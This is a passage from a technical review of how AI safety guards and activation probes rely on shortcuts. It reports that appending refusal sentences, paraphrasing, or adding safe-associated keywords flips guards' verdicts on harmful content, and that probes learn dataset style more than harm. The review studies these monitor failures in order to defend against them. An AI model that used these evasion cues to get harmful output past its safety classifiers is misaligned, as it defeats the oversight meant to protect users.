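| GuardReasoner-1B | 13.52% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 9.94% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| *Training data not public* | | | |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 16.20% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.97% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 6.97% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 3.07% | 6.03% | 3.90% |
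| *Trained on Aegis2.0 or data derived from it* | | | |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 4.27% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 3.54% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The denominators of these rates include responses that the guard had missed from the start, whose verdicts couldn't flip. WildGuard-7B detected 67.38 percent of the unaltered harmful responses, so the added refusals reversed about 56 percent of its correct detections.

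#### Why the controls matter

Adding any sentence makes a response longer and a little stranger, which can move a borderline score across the threshold. For the Llama Nemotron guard, refusal wording flipped 5.57 percent of verdicts and control sentences flipped 5.28 percent, a difference of about one response in 282. Without the controls, the first figure would look like mild reliance on refusal wording. For WildGuard-7B, the difference is 37 percentage points. The controls serve the same purpose as swapping backgrounds within a class, because they make the same kind of edit without the misleading cue.

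For Llama Guard 3 8B and Qwen3Guard-8B, adding refusals flipped the verdict on only about six more responses than the controls did, which is weak evidence of a shortcut. In tests that used another dataset or put the refusal elsewhere in the response, Llama Guard 3 8B mostly had higher flip rates and Qwen3Guard-8B always had lower ones. However, Feng and colleagues report controls for only one dataset and one position.

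The controls can't show whether adding a refusal makes a response harmless. This is unlikely for most responses, because the harmful text is still there word for word, but it could happen if a response's only harm were agreeing with a hateful prompt. If refusals had made many responses harmless, though, the two Nemotron guards should have flipped much more often after refusals than after controls, and they didn't.

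Feng and colleagues also tried a fragment that shared words with a refusal but wasn't one. It flipped none of WildGuard-7B's verdicts, so the shared words alone can't explain the effect.

#### Counting the worst of three

Trying more sentences can raise the combined rate but not lower it, as in Xiao and colleagues' search for the worst background. If each of three sentences independently flipped a random 5 percent of responses, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

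The increase was smaller in practice because the sentences often flipped the same responses. For WildGuard-7B, the strongest refusal alone flipped 37.72 percent, and the other two added nothing. For GuardReasoner-1B, the strongest refusal flipped 17.44 percent, all three together flipped 21.71 percent, and a set of six flipped 28.11 percent. A flip rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many sentences were tried. The comparison with the controls is fair because there were also three controls.

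#### Does the guard mistake the response for a refusal?

Five of the guards also label whether a response is a refusal. If an added refusal sentence changed the harm label by making the guard misread the whole response as a refusal, both labels should change together. When the harm label changed from harmful to harmless, the refusal label also changed from "compliance" to "refusal" in 61.6 percent of cases for WildGuard-7B, but in only 18.6 percent for Qwen3Guard-8B. So in many cases the added sentence changed the harm label without changing the refusal label.

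### What the training data can explain

The three guards trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train had the largest or nearly the largest differences from their controls, and the two trained on Aegis2.0 or data derived from it had the smallest. This pattern suggests that the training data caused the shortcut but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in size, base model, and whether they write out reasoning before answering.

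The datasets are also hard to compare. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes 17,368 pairs of prompts and responses, including 5,200 in which a language model was instructed to refuse. Adding thousands of refusals labeled safe would, on its own, strengthen the association between refusing and safety. Feng and colleagues point instead to the variety of these responses, some of which explain the harm, offer other help or redirect the conversation. A guard trained on them may depend less on the wording of a standard refusal. But Feng and colleagues don't report how many harmful responses in Aegis2.0 contain refusals, so it isn't clear that refusing is any less associated with safety in that dataset.

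Training data can't be the only influence on how often a guard's labels flip. GuardReasoner-1B and GuardReasoner-8B were trained on the same dataset, but refusals flipped the smaller guard's labels on 21.71 percent of responses and the larger guard's on 15.96 percent. The smaller Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models also had higher flip rates than the larger ones in this test.

A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once on WildGuardMix alone and once with added examples of harmful responses that contain refusals. If the second guard flipped about as often after refusals as after controls, the missing examples would be the likely cause. Bastings and colleagues made a similar comparison by training classifiers with and without planted tokens.

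### Removing the shortcut from a trained guard

Feng and colleagues also tried to repair seven of the guards without retraining them. They left out the two Nemotron guards, which had little to repair. Their method searches for the neurons or attention heads that produce the mistaken verdicts. Attention heads combine information from different places in a text.

1. Collect up to 300 cases in which an added refusal reversed a correct verdict, and 150 ordinary responses, half of them real refusals.
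2. Give every attention head and neuron a switch that puts it in either a "keep" group or a "remove" group.
3. Adjust the switches until the first group reproduces the guard's normal answers and the second reproduces its mistaken ones. A penalty keeps the second group small.
4. Set the parts in the second group to zero.

GuardReasoner needed a variant of steps 1 and 3, because its written reasoning differs from one version of a response to the next. The method removed between 0.7 and 8.6 percent of the parts, depending on the guard. The average flip rate over the seven guards fell from 16.39 to 3.44 percent, and WildGuard-7B's fell from 37.72 to 2.85 percent. GuardReasoner-1B improved less, from 21.71 to 11.70 percent. On BeaverTails, a dataset not used for the repair, the average fell from 17.00 to 4.00 percent.

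Before the repair, the control sentences flipped an average of 4.16 percent of responses for the same seven guards. An average of 3.44 percent is therefore about what any added sentence might cause, although Feng and colleagues don't report new control rates for the repaired guards. They also used the same three refusals for the repair and the test, so the guards may have lost their sensitivity to refusals in general or mainly to those three.

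#### What the repair cost

A low flip rate has little value if the guard has become less useful. A classifier that gives every input the same label, for example, has a flip rate of zero. In a version of the repair that removed only neurons, WildGuard-7B's flip rate also fell to zero, but the model then detected only 30.14 percent of harmful responses, which left far fewer correct verdicts that could flip.

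The version the researchers chose did not cause such a collapse. The average share of harmful responses detected rose from 71.63 to 76.70 percent. The average F1 score, which combines this share with the share of "harmful" verdicts that are correct, barely changed, going from 75.26 to 74.96.

A model's F1 score can stay the same even if the model starts labelling more responses harmful. Llama Guard 3 1B detected 181 of the 282 harmful responses before the repair and 218 after it. Its F1 scores imply that its false alarms also rose, from about 79 to 168 among 1,406 harmless responses. Some of the drop in its flip rate may therefore come from a general tendency to answer "harmful". WildGuard-7B changed less, with false alarms rising from about 29 to 47.

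The five guards that label refusals still recognised most real refusals. The average share they recognised fell from 98.88 to 96.89 percent, with the largest loss in WildGuard-7B, from 98.01 to 93.12 percent. The share of harmful responses that these guards labelled as refusals because a refusal had been added fell from 25.27 to 7.66 percent. This suggests that the parts of a guard that produce the shortcut are at least partly different from those it needs to recognise a refusal.

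### Responses reworded with the same meaning

Adding a sentence tests whether a guard relies on a cue that researchers already suspect. Rewording a whole response may reveal sensitivity to cues that nobody has named, but it shows less about which cue caused a change. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guards by rewording responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset. The language model Qwen 1.5 4B wrote the responses, paraphrased them, and judged which paraphrases kept the original meaning.

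Each guard assigned every response a probability of being safe. Pinneri and Louizos used this score to sort the original responses into three bands: confidently unsafe (0.25 or below), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75), and confidently safe (0.75 or above). They counted a response as flipped if any of its paraphrases scored on the opposite side of 0.5 from the original.

| Guard | Confidently safe | Ambiguous | Confidently unsafe |
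|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 83.33% | 50.00% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.80% | 76.92% | 75.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 23.55% | 60.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.77% | 48.58% | 35.71% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 50.00% | 38.90% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 51.35% | 53.12% |

The first row counts a response as flipped if even one paraphrase changes Llama Guard 3 8B's verdict, so it does not mean that half of all rewordings get an unsafe response past the model. If each response had ten paraphrases and each paraphrase had an independent 6.7 percent chance of changing the verdict, half of the responses would count as flipped.

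The bands also depend on the guard's own scores, so a "confidently unsafe" response isn't necessarily one that people judged harmful, and some flips to "safe" may correct false alarms.

#### How many responses are in each band

Pinneri and Louizos don't give the sizes of the bands, but the percentages provide some clues. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B must have had over 1,500 responses in its safe band for the rate to be 0.06 percent. The unsafe bands may have been much smaller. For Llama Guard 3 8B, 59.09 percent of all responses with scores below 0.5 flipped. The smallest group that fits this rate is 22 responses, with 13 flipped, though multiples such as 26 out of 44 also fit. In a group of 22, a single response would change the rate by 4.5 points, and the confidently unsafe band within that group would be smaller still.

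#### Whether the paraphrases kept the meaning

Errors by the small model that wrote and checked the paraphrases could produce much the same pattern as the one in the table. If the model softens a hateful response, "safe" may be the correct answer for the paraphrase. The model is less likely to make a harmless response hateful by accident, so its errors would mostly raise the flip rate in the unsafe band.

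In one published example, rewording "Don't let anyone in." as "Prevent any unauthorized access." raised Llama Guard 3 8B's safety score from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence excludes fewer people and sounds like routine security advice, so the change in score isn't clearly a mistake.

Pinneri and Louizos tested the model as a judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted as having the same meaning, 64.12 percent met the researchers' standard for a match. Keeping only the model's most confident answers raised this to 91.67 percent, but it then found just 6.51 percent of the matching pairs.

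Fewer than 36 percent of the accepted paraphrases should be wrong, because most of those test pairs didn't match, whereas most paraphrases presumably do. At its ordinary setting, the judge accepted 57 percent of matching pairs and about 10 percent of the others. If 90 percent of the paraphrases it judged were good, about 2 percent of those it accepted would be bad. Even this small share could matter, because one paraphrase is enough for a flip. With ten accepted paraphrases per response, about 18 percent of responses would have at least one bad paraphrase. If only 70 percent of the paraphrases it judged were good, that figure would rise to about 53 percent.

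Not every bad paraphrase would cause a flip, so these figures are upper limits for the damage under those assumptions. But the judge may overlook errors more often in its own writing than in other people's. A substantial part of the 35 to 75 percent rates in the unsafe band could come from changed meanings. Having people label the responses in that band without seeing the originals would largely show how much, and it would be quick if the band is as small as it seems.

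Pinneri and Louizos found better evidence that wording affects the guards by also using refusals that people had written and checked. Errors by the small model can't explain differences between these refusals' scores. Llama Guard 3 8B gave one refusal an average safety score of 0.976 over many prompts, but for at least one prompt it scored that refusal 0.988 lower than another.

#### Harmless prompts reworded

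Starting from harmless prompts avoids part of the labelling problem, since every rejection is an error as long as the paraphrase is harmless too. Punjabi, in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, paraphrased 150 harmless prompts and tested five guards on the results. At their default thresholds, the guards rejected between 5 and 92 percent of the paraphrases. These are error rates rather than flip rates, because they count a rejected paraphrase even if the guard also rejected the original prompt. The prompts came from two benchmarks for unnecessary refusals, so the guards probably make fewer errors on everyday requests.

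Punjabi then set a separate threshold for each prompt, based on the scores of its paraphrases. This reduced the false alarm rate to 11–23 percent, but the share of harmful prompts detected on a benchmark fell from 36–100 percent to 10–42 percent.

### Training a guard to give paraphrases the same score

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to be more consistent. They chose one target score for each set of paraphrases and adjusted the guard to bring its scores closer to that target. The training needed no human labels, so when the scores in a set conflicted, the target determined which verdict they moved towards.

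Training a guard towards the mean score, the obvious target, can make correct verdicts wrong. Suppose a guard gives five versions of a hateful sentence the safety scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.98 and 0.99. The first three verdicts are right and the last two are wrong. The mean is 0.51, just above the threshold, so a guard that learned to give all five versions this score would label them all safe. This would remove the flips between versions but make the three correct verdicts wrong.

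In the experiment, training towards the mean lowered flip rates the most in some bands, but it pushed scores up so far that some guards no longer confidently rated any response as unsafe. Average accuracy on BeaverTails fell, in relative terms, by 0.7 percent for the larger guards and 1.3 percent for the smaller ones.

The researchers' own method sets the target according to how the scores are spread. If a few scores are much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.20 in the example. If a few are much lower, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 percent for the larger guards and 2.4 percent for the smaller ones. The method still can't identify the right verdict, so if a guard gave four of five hateful versions a high safety score, training would move the fifth towards the wrong answer.

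#### Flip rates that fall without a change in verdicts

With this method, the average flip rate fell from 36.08 to 14.90 percent. But the average gives the three bands equal weight, even though the safe band may contain many times more responses than the unsafe one. The results are less favourable when the responses are split at 0.5. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the flip rate fell from 59.09 to 50.00 percent among unsafe responses but rose from 0.54 to 1.59 percent among safe ones. The rate among safe responses rose for five of the six guards.

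With 1,500 safe responses, that rise would add about 16 flips for Llama Guard 3 8B. If the unsafe group had only 22 responses, it started with 13 flips, so the total number of flips across both groups may have gone up.

Another experiment by the researchers shows how misleading the bands can be. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, which moves scores towards 0.5 but never across it, so it can't change a verdict or add or remove a flip. Yet it lowered ShieldGemma 2B's average flip rate over the three bands from 34.99 to 1.00 percent, because many stable responses moved into the ambiguous band. When the responses were split at 0.5 instead, the flip rates stayed at 63.64 percent for unsafe responses and 0.84 percent for safe ones.

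### Keywords in prompts

Refusal wording is a cue in responses. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for cues in prompts. They scored how strongly each word w goes with a label y in a guard's training data:

association(w, y) = p(w, y) × log[p(y given w) ÷ p(y)]

The first factor gives more weight to common words, and the second to words that appear more often with one label than chance would predict. In WildGuard's training prompts, the strongest signs of the safe label were the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts tended to be questions, while harmful ones tended to be commands beginning with words such as "Write" or "Create".

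The researchers then tested two guards, WildGuard and NemoGuard (which was trained on Aegis2.0), with the 100 words most strongly associated with each label. They made incoherent strings of up to 100 harmful-associated words and counted every rejection as an error. Both guards generally rejected these strings more often as the number of words grew, and more often than strings of random words from the model's vocabulary. The random words are an imperfect control because many of them will be rare, whereas the scoring formula favours common words.

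In the second test, they added safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard wrongly accepted 20 of the altered prompts (3 percent), and NemoGuard accepted 135 (20 percent). The added words did not cause all of these errors, because the guards' detection rates on the same benchmark imply that WildGuard would have accepted about 5 of the unaltered prompts and NemoGuard about 40.

#### Do keywords decide the verdict?

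WildGuard made fewer false alarms on benchmarks whose safe prompts contained more of the words associated with safe prompts in its training data. On XSTest, where these words made up 29.4 percent of the words in safe prompts, 98.4 percent of the prompts WildGuard flagged were harmful. On JailbreakBench, where they made up 3.7 percent, 68.8 percent of the flagged prompts were harmful. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the words.

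XSTest also provides evidence that WildGuard uses more than keywords, although keywords can influence its verdicts. XSTest's harmful prompts contain more safe-associated words than harmful-associated ones (36.2 percent compared with 13.5 percent), the reverse of the pattern in the training data. WildGuard still detected 91.5 percent of these prompts.

#### Subtracting the effect of the words

Tasawong and colleagues tried to correct for the keywords without retraining the guard. They shuffled the words of each prompt to destroy its meaning, ran the guard on the shuffled prompt, and subtracted a fraction of that score from the original prompt's score. They did this separately for each kind of keyword and averaged the results over six benchmarks.

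| Correction to WildGuard | Harmful prompts detected | Flagged prompts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| Full subtraction for harmful-associated words | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| Full subtraction for safe-associated words | 95.0% | 65.1% |

Each correction reduced one kind of error and increased the other. One reason may be that shuffling the words doesn't remove all of the real evidence. The words in a request for poison-making instructions are evidence of harm in any order, so the subtraction removes some of that evidence along with the shortcut.

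### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The three tests change different things and count the results differently.

| | Refusal added | Response reworded | Keywords added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tested | response | response | prompt |
| What stays the same | every original word | the meaning, if the paraphrase is good | every original word |
| Starting examples | harmful according to the dataset | sorted by the guard's own score | harmful according to the dataset |
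| What counts | a change to "harmless" after any of three sentences | a change in either direction after any paraphrase | all harmful prompts accepted, including earlier misses |
| Comparison | neutral sentences | none | random words |

Adding a refusal flipped Llama Guard 3 8B's label on 6.38 percent of harmful responses, and rewording flipped it on 50 percent of the responses the model had confidently labeled unsafe. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the rewording test used different texts and possibly more versions of each, and no control removed the effect of bad paraphrases. WildGuard's rates of 37.72 percent for refusals and 3 percent for keywords also don't show that it depends more on refusals, since the refusal test changed responses and the keyword test changed prompts.

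The same model and cue can produce very different results depending on the test. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 general-purpose language models to judge which of two responses was safer. When the two were identical except for an added apology, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points. When the responses came from two different models, adding the apology to all of one model's responses changed that model's win rate by only 15 points. The apology had more influence in the first test because the responses differed in no other way.

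To compare a guard's sensitivity to different cues, a tester would have to apply each change to the same responses, whose labels people had checked, and make the same number of altered versions of each response for every cue. Each kind of change would also need its own control. For rewording, this could be a second set of paraphrases that people had confirmed had the same meaning as the originals, which would show how many of the guard's changed verdicts came from changes in meaning.

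## Probes and filters that learn how a dataset was written

Developers often take harmful prompts from one collection, such as the safety benchmark AdvBench, and harmless prompts from another, such as Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions for training chat models. Prompts from the two collections also differ in length, punctuation, phrasing and subject. A classifier trained on them can be right almost every time by recognising which collection a prompt came from, much as the pneumonia classifier recognised the hospital.

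This confound is harder to test than a single telltale phrase, such as a refusal, which a tester can add or delete. A collection's style consists of many weak cues. Suppose ten independent cues each double the odds that a prompt comes from the harmful collection. Together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If a tester removes one cue, the other nine still multiply them by 512, so the classifier's answer hardly changes, and every cue looks unimportant when tested alone.

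Worst-group accuracy doesn't help either. Waterbirds had 240 training images that broke the pattern, but when harmful and harmless prompts are collected separately, there may be no harmless prompts in the harmful style and no harmful prompts in the harmless style. Two of the four groups then have no examples on which to measure accuracy.

### Harmless requests in a harmful style

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 at the end of each prompt. Each probe learned to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one collection of harmless prompts. On new prompts from the same two collections, accuracy was always above 98 percent.

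Models that only count words and short phrases scored 84 to 100 percent, mostly over 95. Words are therefore enough to separate these collections, though this doesn't prove that the probes use them. Probes on the first layer, where the language model has hardly begun to process the prompt, also scored 94 to 98 percent.

The probes did much worse on collections they hadn't seen. Those trained on Alpaca and a harmful collection called ForbiddenQuestions detected between 0.4 and 15.2 percent of AdvBench's harmful prompts. Guessing would have detected half, but the probes classified most of them as harmless. They may have learned to tell commands from questions, because Alpaca consists largely of commands and ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. AdvBench also consists largely of commands, so a probe that had learned this difference would classify most of its prompts as harmless.

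#### Replacing the harmful object

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each harmful prompt with something innocuous, while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label changes to "harmless", but the probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of the cleaned prompts as harmful, depending on the model and the collections.

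In this partner test, unlike in an invariance test, the answer should change. A probe that labelled everything harmful would also fail, but these probes had recognised nearly all of the ordinary harmless prompts as harmless. They must have been responding to something the cleaned prompts share with the harmful originals.

That something could be harmful content that GPT-4o failed to remove. Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models judged 96.5 to 100 percent of the original prompts correctly. The paper doesn't report the models' judgments of the cleaned prompts, which would have helped check the cleaning.

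#### Rewording the cleaned prompts

GPT-4o also reworded the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection now labelled 82.7 to 100 percent of the reworded prompts harmless. The table shows the share of prompts these probes flagged as harmful.

| | Original phrasing | Reworded by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | nearly all | not reported |
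| Harmless replacement | 64–79% | 0–17% |

The original phrasing added roughly 58 to 77 percentage points to the share of harmless requests that the probes flagged. Replacing the harmful content lowered the flagged share by about 20 to 36 points, so the probes weren't completely insensitive to harm, or at least to the words that express it. They also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, which are harmless questions that contain alarming words.

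The rewording could have worked by removing the style of the harmful collection or by adding the style of the harmless one. An earlier OpenAI model generated most of Alpaca, so prompts reworded by GPT-4o may resemble Alpaca's prompts. Wang and colleagues don't report how similar the two are. The probes rely on style in both cases, but the consequences differ. A probe that recognises AdvBench's style will miss harmful requests in any other style, while one that recognises Alpaca's style may flag ordinary requests that are written differently.

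It would help to fill the table's missing cell by testing the probes on harmful requests reworded by GPT-4o. If these requests got through, a user could evade the probes by rewording alone. Testers could also rewrite harmless prompts in a style unlike either collection, to see which of the two styles the probes detect.

### Probes trained on prompts with matched words

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is inherent in probing, but it may come largely from their training data, on which any classifier could do well by learning style. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, instead trained probes on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. For example, XSTest pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?"

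On types of prompt left out of training, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a text-only classifier. AUC, also written AUROC, measures how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, and 0.5 is chance. On prompts from other sources, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Probes can therefore detect more than a simple text classifier does, but they still respond partly to the appearance of harm.

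*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports a more extreme result, in which removing the most predictive words lowered probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. Losing information alone would bring the AUROC towards 0.5. Below 0.10, the probes scored harmless prompts higher than harmful ones in over 90 percent of pairs, so reversing their scores would give an accurate ranking. The probes depended heavily on the removed words, but something in the remaining text must also have consistently shifted their scores in the wrong direction. This seems to be a new cue, perhaps created by the editing.

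### Holding out a whole dataset

Because ordinary test prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts, Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes by leaving out one dataset at a time:

1. Combine all the datasets except one and train a probe on them.
2. Test the probe on the dataset left out.
3. Repeat until every dataset has been left out once.

The study used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts include direct requests for harmful content, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system processes, such as an email. Fomin merged two similar datasets for these tests, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so anything that identifies one of these eleven datasets also reveals the label.

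| Language model | AUC with ordinary cross-validation | AUC with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. The gaps for individual datasets varied much more. With Llama, accuracy on a dataset of attempts to extract a password fell from 99.5 to 79.4 percent when no training prompts came from that dataset. On another dataset, it fell only from 97.9 to 96.7 percent. A probe on Llama detected 98.9 percent of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, while a probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

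#### What the gap includes

Leaving out a dataset also removes relevant examples, so the gap doesn't directly measure shortcut reliance. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, the probe detected 44.6 percent of their prompts, down from 71.1 percent when each was left out separately. A probe trained on few direct requests for harmful content may not have learned to detect them.

Differences in scale between the probes may also add to the gap. The AUCs in the last column combine scores from 17 probes, one for each dataset left out. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the combined ranking gets worse even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. The best threshold for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so a developer who set one threshold for all of them would lose accuracy for this reason too.

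#### Dataset identity and harm

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1 percent of the time using Llama's final-layer activations and 96.6 percent using features extracted from an earlier layer, compared with about 6 percent by chance. Decoding an attribute doesn't show that another probe uses it, so the harm probe may not rely on dataset identity.

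To look for a connection, Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets and measured how much of the harm probe's direction lay in the space they span. The harm probe had 9.2 percent of its squared length there, compared with an average of 0.39 percent (16 ÷ 4,096) for a random direction in the 4,096-dimensional activations.

Even a perfect harm detector should show some overlap, because many of the datasets contain only one label, so knowing whether a prompt is harmful rules out several of them. Removing the 16 directions before training lowered average accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Without the 16 directions, accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The directions therefore seem to carry useful evidence of harm as well as dataset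 identity, and a developer can't remove the information about dataset identity without losing some of the evidence of harm.

#### Counting shortcut features

For a closer look, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns activations into a long list of features of which only a few are active for any text. A probe gives each feature a weight. Fomin compared the weight of each feature j before and after leaving out each dataset i:

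retention of j = min over i of [weight of j without dataset i ÷ weight of j with every dataset]

If a feature's weight is 2.0 with every dataset included and falls as low as 0.8 when one is left out, its retention is 0.4. Fomin counts features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this rule, 14 of Llama's 50 most heavily weighted features (28 percent) are shortcuts. This share depends strongly on the threshold. It would be 14 percent at 0.3 and 56 percent at 0.7.

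Retention also doesn't distinguish shortcuts from useful features that can be learned from only one dataset. If one dataset contains all the training examples of an attack, a feature that detects this attack will lose weight when that dataset is left out. Removing all the features labelled as shortcuts changed the average AUC on datasets with both labels by only 0.1 points. Fomin suggests that other features compensated and doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

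#### How this differs from a swap test

Testing on a held-out dataset changes many features of the data at once, so it can expose reliance on cues that nobody has thought of. But it doesn't show which cue mattered, and it misses cues that all the datasets share. If every harmful dataset consists of curt commands and every harmless one consists of polite questions, a filter that detects curtness will do just as well on the held-out dataset.

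A swap test would catch this filter by presenting the same request in both tones. Because the request stays the same, a lack of training examples for that kind of request can't explain a changed answer. But the tester has to suspect tone first and be able to change it without changing anything else. A poor result on a held-out dataset is a good reason to compare that dataset's style with the training data's and then run swap tests on the differences.

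### Which of two features a classifier learns

Testers can also build a dataset that breaks the usual association between two features. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) did this for probes that supposedly detect whether a language model represents a prompt as a test. Test prompts usually come in a benchmark's format, unlike ordinary prompts. The paper used a two-by-two dataset that partly separated format from purpose, and the probes responded overwhelmingly to format.

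An experiment from August 2026 applied a similar design to 37 text features, such as language, formality, lying and harmful advice. Each pair of features gives four kinds of passage. The researchers trained a classifier on two kinds and tested it on the other two. For example, they might train it on Spanish code labeled X and English prose labeled Y, so that either language or the presence of code is enough to determine the label. The classifier's labels for Spanish prose and English code then show which feature it learned, because the two features predict different labels for those passages.

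The researchers could build 663 such pairs and tested each with the association in both directions, for 1,326 pairings. They used probes on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and also fine-tuned it, which adjusts the model's own parameters.

#### The strength score

The result of a pairing is a number. For each of the two test cells, the researchers took the log-odds in favour of the label that the first feature points to, and averaged them. They then gave every feature a strength s, chosen so that the differences between strengths match these results as closely as possible:

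average log-odds for A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Suppose the log-odds favour language over code by 6 on Spanish prose and by 4 on English code. The average is 5, so language should have a strength 5 higher than code. These strengths work much like chess ratings. If the log-odds in another pairing favour code over harmful advice by 3, the strengths predict that language will be favoured over harmful advice by 8.

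When the researchers fitted the strengths to all pairs but one, they correctly predicted the stronger feature in the omitted pair 96.5 percent of the time with probes and 92.4 percent with fine-tuning. A single number per feature therefore explains most of the pairwise results, although the two methods ranked the features differently.

Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. So if the harmful and harmless examples in a training set also differ in style, a classifier is likely to learn the style. Fine-tuning relied more on harmfulness in a larger, 27-billion-parameter model, but the other safety features improved less.

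#### Why probes follow the larger difference

For probes that average the activations over a whole passage, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Let m be the average activation over all four kinds of passage. Spanish shifts it by a and English by −a, while code shifts it by b and prose by −b. The training classes then average m + a + b and m − a − b, and a simple probe scores passages along the direction between them, a + b. Spanish prose averages m + a − b, so its score relative to the midpoint is

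(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

If language shifts the activations further than code does, the score is positive and the probe follows the language. The probe has no information about which of the two the developer intended it to follow.

Lying could be such a weak feature because a lie may change only one word, whereas switching languages changes nearly all of them. But when the researchers made the weaker feature more intense, for instance by making every sentence in a passage false, the winning feature changed in only one of the 663 probe results. The amount of false text is therefore at most part of the explanation. Lying may simply have little effect on the activations of a small model.

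#### Naming the intended feature

The researchers also tried telling the model which feature to use, with instructions such as "classify the passage by how many specific figures it contains". With fine-tuning, these instructions moved the classifier towards the named feature in most pairings. They hardly changed the probes that averaged over the passage, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it.

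David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, got better results by putting the instruction after the prompt and reading the activations at the end of the instruction. They tested probes on held-out datasets from 13 benchmarks. Asking the model to classify the prompt as malicious or benign raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma, but by only 0.6 on Qwen, where the AUC was already high.

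Asking for a choice between "A" and "B", without explaining what they meant, worked about as well, so naming the intended feature can't explain most of this gain. The gains were 3.6 points on Llama and 2.7 on Gemma. Naming the real classes helped mainly when the threshold allowed false alarms on just 1 percent of harmless prompts. A classification instruction can therefore improve a probe, but neither result suggests that naming harmfulness reliably directs the probe to it.

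#### How far to trust the ranking

The main results come from a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The ranking for probes was almost the same on four other models with up to 32 billion parameters, but the results for fine-tuning were somewhat less consistent. Every pairing used a perfect association, and a language model wrote most of the passages. Real collections overlap more, so the strengths can't predict how much a particular filter relies on style.

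An AI system ran most of the experiments, following a person's ideas. The author checked the reports and some of the results but didn't review the code in detail, and was most concerned about how the passages had been generated. The author thought at least one conclusion was more likely than not to be wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80 percent chance of being correct. The calculation above also predicts that probes follow the feature with the larger effect on activations, so that general finding is easier to trust than the exact rank of any feature.

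### Adding the missing examples

The direct remedy is to collect examples for the empty groups, such as harmless requests written in the style of the harmful collection. In the August 2026 experiment, the number of such counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training data, as the compression account of simplicity bias predicts.

Adding one complete group was enough in 69 percent of cases. The researchers trained classifiers on three of the four kinds of passage, labeled by the weaker feature, and tested them on the fourth. The classifiers failed consistently when the difference in strength between the features was more than about 12.7, and most of the failures involved safety features such as lying. Developers may therefore need all four groups for the features they care about most.

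Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built datasets from minimal pairs, which are two examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. They had Claude rewrite harmful requests from 31 public collections in the style of an ordinary user. Claude also wrote a harmless twin of each request, keeping as many of the words as possible. In one pair, a question about printing "twenty pound" notes became one about printing "stage money".

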